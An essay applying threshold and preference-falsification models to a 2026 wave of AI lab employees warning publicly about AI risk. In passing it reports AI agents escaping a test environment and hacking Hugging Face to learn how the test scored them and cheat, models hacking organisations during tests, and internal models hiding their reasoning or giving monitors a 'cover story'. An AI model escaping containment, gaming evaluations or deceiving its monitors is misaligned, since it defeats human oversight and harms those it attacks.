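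Lab B is the same except that the second employee has a threshold of 2 instead of 1. The employee with a threshold of 0 speaks, but nobody joins her because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak.

In general, let *F*(*n*) be the number of employees whose threshold is *n* or lower. If *n* people have spoken so far, *F*(*n*) will have spoken by the next round. The process stops when *F*(*n*) = *n*.

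| People who have spoken (*n*) | Willing to speak in Lab A | Willing to speak in Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

Ten people end up speaking out in Lab A and only one in Lab B, even though the average threshold is 4.5 in Lab A and 4.6 in Lab B. A journalist would probably describe Lab A as a company in revolt and Lab B as having one eccentric employee. Granovetter made a similar point about newspaper reports of riots.

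Lab B's silence is also fragile. If any of the nine quiet employees resigned and spoke out for her own reasons, two people would have spoken, and everyone else would follow. Kuran used this idea in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody. People had hidden how close they were to joining a protest, so neither the governments nor the dissidents could see that a small event might bring out huge crowds.

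The model counts every speaker equally, but an engineer at an AI lab may care much more about what her own manager says than about what Geoffrey Hinton says. In the model, people also become more willing to speak as more of their colleagues do, but someone who wants to make a difference may see less point in repeating a warning that fifty other people have already given.

### From July to September 2026

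In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to Smartmania, the two groups found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to find a way to cheat.

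Other companies soon reported similar incidents. ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed days later that three of its models had hacked three organisations during tests, and that Meta described a similar case in early August. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the companies were building AI too quickly. Nine people told the New York Times about these conversations, according to The Straits Times.

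The Pacing the Frontier letter also appeared in July. Hundreds of signatures became public at about the same time, so no ordinary employee had to go first. The total had passed 1,300 by September, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

267 of the early signatories withheld their names, although the request was mild and some of the industry's most powerful people had signed it. They may have needed to see many more people sign by name before they would do the same, or they may not have known when they signed how many others would sign. An anonymous signature still adds to the total, which can encourage someone else to sign by name.

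Senior people at OpenAI began to sound alarmed shortly before Coxon resigned. In early September, Sam Altman said that models were becoming "superhuman" in some capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). On 6 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing to build AI that improves itself was risky. Nolan reports that Pachocki supported both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules.

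Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent about three years helping to train models, mostly at OpenAI. He told the New York Times that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made him more worried, but that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped". In his post, he urged other researchers to "take this moment to call for different conditions" instead of carrying on because "it's happening anyway".

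Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly supported his account that night. Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called the account "broadly accurate". Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to "slow down". On 11 September Andreas Kirsch, who still worked at Google DeepMind, wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all", whether through near-term risks, long-term risks or both.

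Some employees also began to organise. On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which helps workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked people who stayed in their jobs to consider how to use their leverage. According to The Straits Times, some employees urged their top executives to pause development, and some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

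On 12 September Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Altman also agreed and said that the pace of development had been a "primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI, according to Business Today. He wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

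Companies can have thresholds for slowing down, just as employees have thresholds for speaking. Altman had told staff that OpenAI was willing to decelerate alongside rival labs. If every lab will slow down only after another one has, each has a threshold of 1 and none of them starts, even if every chief executive wants to. But Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem and "could just stop unilaterally", The Standard reports.

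Irving was one of the people Palisade Research filmed for frominside.ai, a website it launched at the end of September to reach people beyond social media. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said in his video that it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or leave everyone dead. Other participants said the labs celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. If so, an employee could lose status by raising concerns even if nobody threatened her job, which is the kind of social penalty Kuran described.

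### Since October

*Nächster OpenAI-Mitarbeiter warnt und wirft hin* (Diemer, 2026) reports that another OpenAI employee left in early October and criticised how the company handled safety. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, urged AI whistleblowers to testify as the council considered new safeguards, and asked Coxon to appear at a hearing on 5 October.

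Employees also had more reason to keep quiet that month, because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and Google DeepMind staff discovered a lifetime ban on criticism in their contracts.

The most alarming new claims came in late November from Mills's unnamed sources. They said that recent advances had shocked researchers, and that some internal models had hidden their reasoning or produced a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

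Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, considered the alarm nearly universal, but two dozen anonymous sources can't show that. Before September, the public may have underestimated how many insiders were worried, but after so many warnings it could easily overestimate the number.

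Coxon's experience shows other employees what can happen to someone who speaks early. In November he told an audience at Stanford that his OpenAI shares were "blood money" but that he liked money. People mocked him online, and a few days later he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* describes him at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on its first day of trading, where he called on the company to refuse to build AI that improves itself. He said the attention had surprised him but he felt "fine". An employee watching him might worry more about becoming famous than about her career.

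Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, published in November, proposes a way to make speaking safer. The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activity", in which two or more American workers act together over their working conditions, even without a formal union. A company could not legally fire employees just for belonging to such a group or planning demands with other members.

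In Lab B, this could raise the number of speakers from one to ten. An employee who is afraid to be the first or second critic could agree with a colleague to speak together. Both would then have some legal protection, and two critics would be enough for the next person to join.

The Act generally excludes supervisors from this protection, which probably leaves out many of the senior researchers whose warnings would carry the most weight. A fear that AI will kill everyone is also not obviously a complaint about working conditions. The essay argues that many safety issues do affect the workplace, because AI that can improve itself would also take researchers' jobs. It adds that good AI researchers are so hard to replace that a company would not want to fire a dozen of them even if the law allowed it.

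The essay also argues that workers at different labs could negotiate a slowdown with less antitrust scrutiny than the companies would face. Researchers at OpenAI could refuse to build a model that hides its reasoning if researchers at Anthropic promised to refuse too. Such an agreement would address the fear that a rival will do whatever one's own lab won't. It would also give a small group of employees a lot of power over a technology that affects everyone else.

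### Did insiders reveal old fears or develop new ones?

The leaked Anthropic messages are the best evidence that employees had been holding back, because the people who wrote them treated Coxon's fear as one they already shared. Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, told the New York Times that people had avoided speaking too publicly because they feared seeming "too alarmist, too extreme", which fits Kuran's theory well. He described the events of September as a dam break. Leahy campaigns for AI regulation and benefits from the idea that many more insiders agree with him, but the messages support what he said.

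The timing also suggests that people were responding to each other. Coxon resigned eight weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but Hubinger posted only hours after Coxon did. Hubinger can hardly have learned anything important about AI in those hours, so Coxon's post almost certainly prompted him to speak that day. This doesn't mean that he had been hiding his view until then, since someone might speak up simply because a subject he knows well is suddenly in the news.

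The messages count against pluralistic ignorance, at least among the people who wrote them. If they had all been saying the same thing, they already knew their colleagues were worried and may have been unsure only whether anyone would support them publicly. Pluralistic ignorance could be more common at OpenAI, where Coxon said staff had not absorbed what was at stake. Daniel Kokotajlo told Reuters that many former colleagues had contacted him privately about their concerns since the Hugging Face attack. Some may have confided in him because they did not know who at work would agree.

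Several of the best-known speakers had already made their concerns public, so they can't be examples of people who finally felt able to admit a fear. Hubinger was the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a paper on how an AI system could acquire goals its developers never intended. Amodei had given a public estimate of the risk in 2023, and Kokotajlo had been warning the public since he left OpenAI in 2024. They could still have made it easier for less prominent colleagues to speak, since an employee risks less by agreeing with her chief executive than by contradicting him.

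Other people do seem to have become more worried. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) adds that he was not sure of the answer. Unless Clark was misrepresenting his past views, this doubt was new, and he was not following Coxon. Coxon told Axios that models that detect when researchers are testing them used to be science fiction but were now "just a daily fact" of the work.

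AI commentator Andrew Curran dates the change even earlier. He wrote that attitudes began to change in June among people he knew at the labs, as internal tests showed models becoming more capable and more persistent. This is only his impression of his own acquaintances. If he is right, test results the public could not see had alarmed some insiders before the Hugging Face attack. They would then have kept quiet for about three months, rather than hiding a fear for years.

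The audience had also changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that Coxon's warning was much like earlier ones that far fewer people read. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024 got 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 got about one million. Between February and September, most of the American public turned against data centres. In one survey, 64% of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Republicans and Democrats both took Coxon seriously, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

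A more receptive audience could lower everyone's threshold at once. An employee who feared seeming too alarmist in 2024 had less to fear once a Republican senator was saying similar things. She could speak for the first time in September even if she had learned nothing new about AI and did not care how many colleagues had spoken.

Wilcox (2026) argues in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* that the warning only looked spontaneous, because a communications firm called DEY was seeking interviews for Coxon. The column is hostile to Anthropic and treats the company's warnings as a way to influence regulation. Even if he is right about the firm, a planned announcement can still lead other people to speak. Help with interviews also doesn't explain why Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, supported Coxon the same night.

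Some people may have become more worried only because others said they were. Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. In a related process, called an information cascade, people stop relying on their own judgement because so many others seem to agree. If a researcher privately thinks the danger is small, but five colleagues she respects say it is large, she might reasonably defer to them and repeat the warning. An outsider would then count six worried experts, even though her warning added no new information.

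Lichtenberg notes that a true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one, so how widely a claim spreads is poor evidence about the danger. Information cascades are probably less common among safety researchers, who can examine the models for themselves, than among employees who know about the risks only from their colleagues.

Old fears and new evidence can also combine. If the Hugging Face attack lowered one hesitant Lab B employee's threshold from 2 to 1, all ten employees would speak instead of one. An outsider would probably conclude that the attack had changed nine people's minds, though it had only made one person slightly more willing to speak. This combination may be the best explanation of September 2026, because it fits both the new doubts that some people described and how quickly others followed Coxon.

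The threshold model is easy to fit to events after they happen, which is a serious weakness. Nobody measured the thresholds before Sharma's resignation, so people can say they were too high for it to start a wave in February, but could also have used the model to explain a wave if one had started.

Dated private estimates would be a better test. An employee who publicly put the chance of extinction at 15% in September 2026 had been holding back if she privately wrote the same figure in January, but had changed her mind if she wrote 2%. A court case or an employee's diary could provide such evidence, though a few examples would not show which pattern was more common.

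Repeated anonymous surveys could show what happened across a whole lab. If anonymous estimates of risk stayed the same from spring to autumn while public warnings increased, the better explanation would be that people had been hiding their concern. If the estimates and the warnings rose together, new evidence would be the better explanation. AI Impacts' survey from December 2024 suggests that much of the concern in the wider field was old, but it can't show what happened inside the frontier labs.

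Knowing who spoke and in what order would also help. If new evidence was the main cause, we would expect the people who worked with the strongest unreleased models to have spoken first, whether or not their friends had. If employees had been waiting for each other, we would expect later speakers to have been close to someone who had already spoken, and some of them to have had no access to the newest models.

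The dismissals at OpenAI are another possible test, because they made speaking riskier without making AI safer. If thresholds matter, OpenAI's employees should have given fewer warnings under their own names afterwards, while the concerns they expressed anonymously stayed as strong as before. The unnamed sources in November fit this prediction, but reporters relied on unnamed sources before the dismissals too. A researcher could count the public warnings by current OpenAI staff in the three months before the dismissals and the three months after, and compare any fall with the change at Anthropic over the same period.
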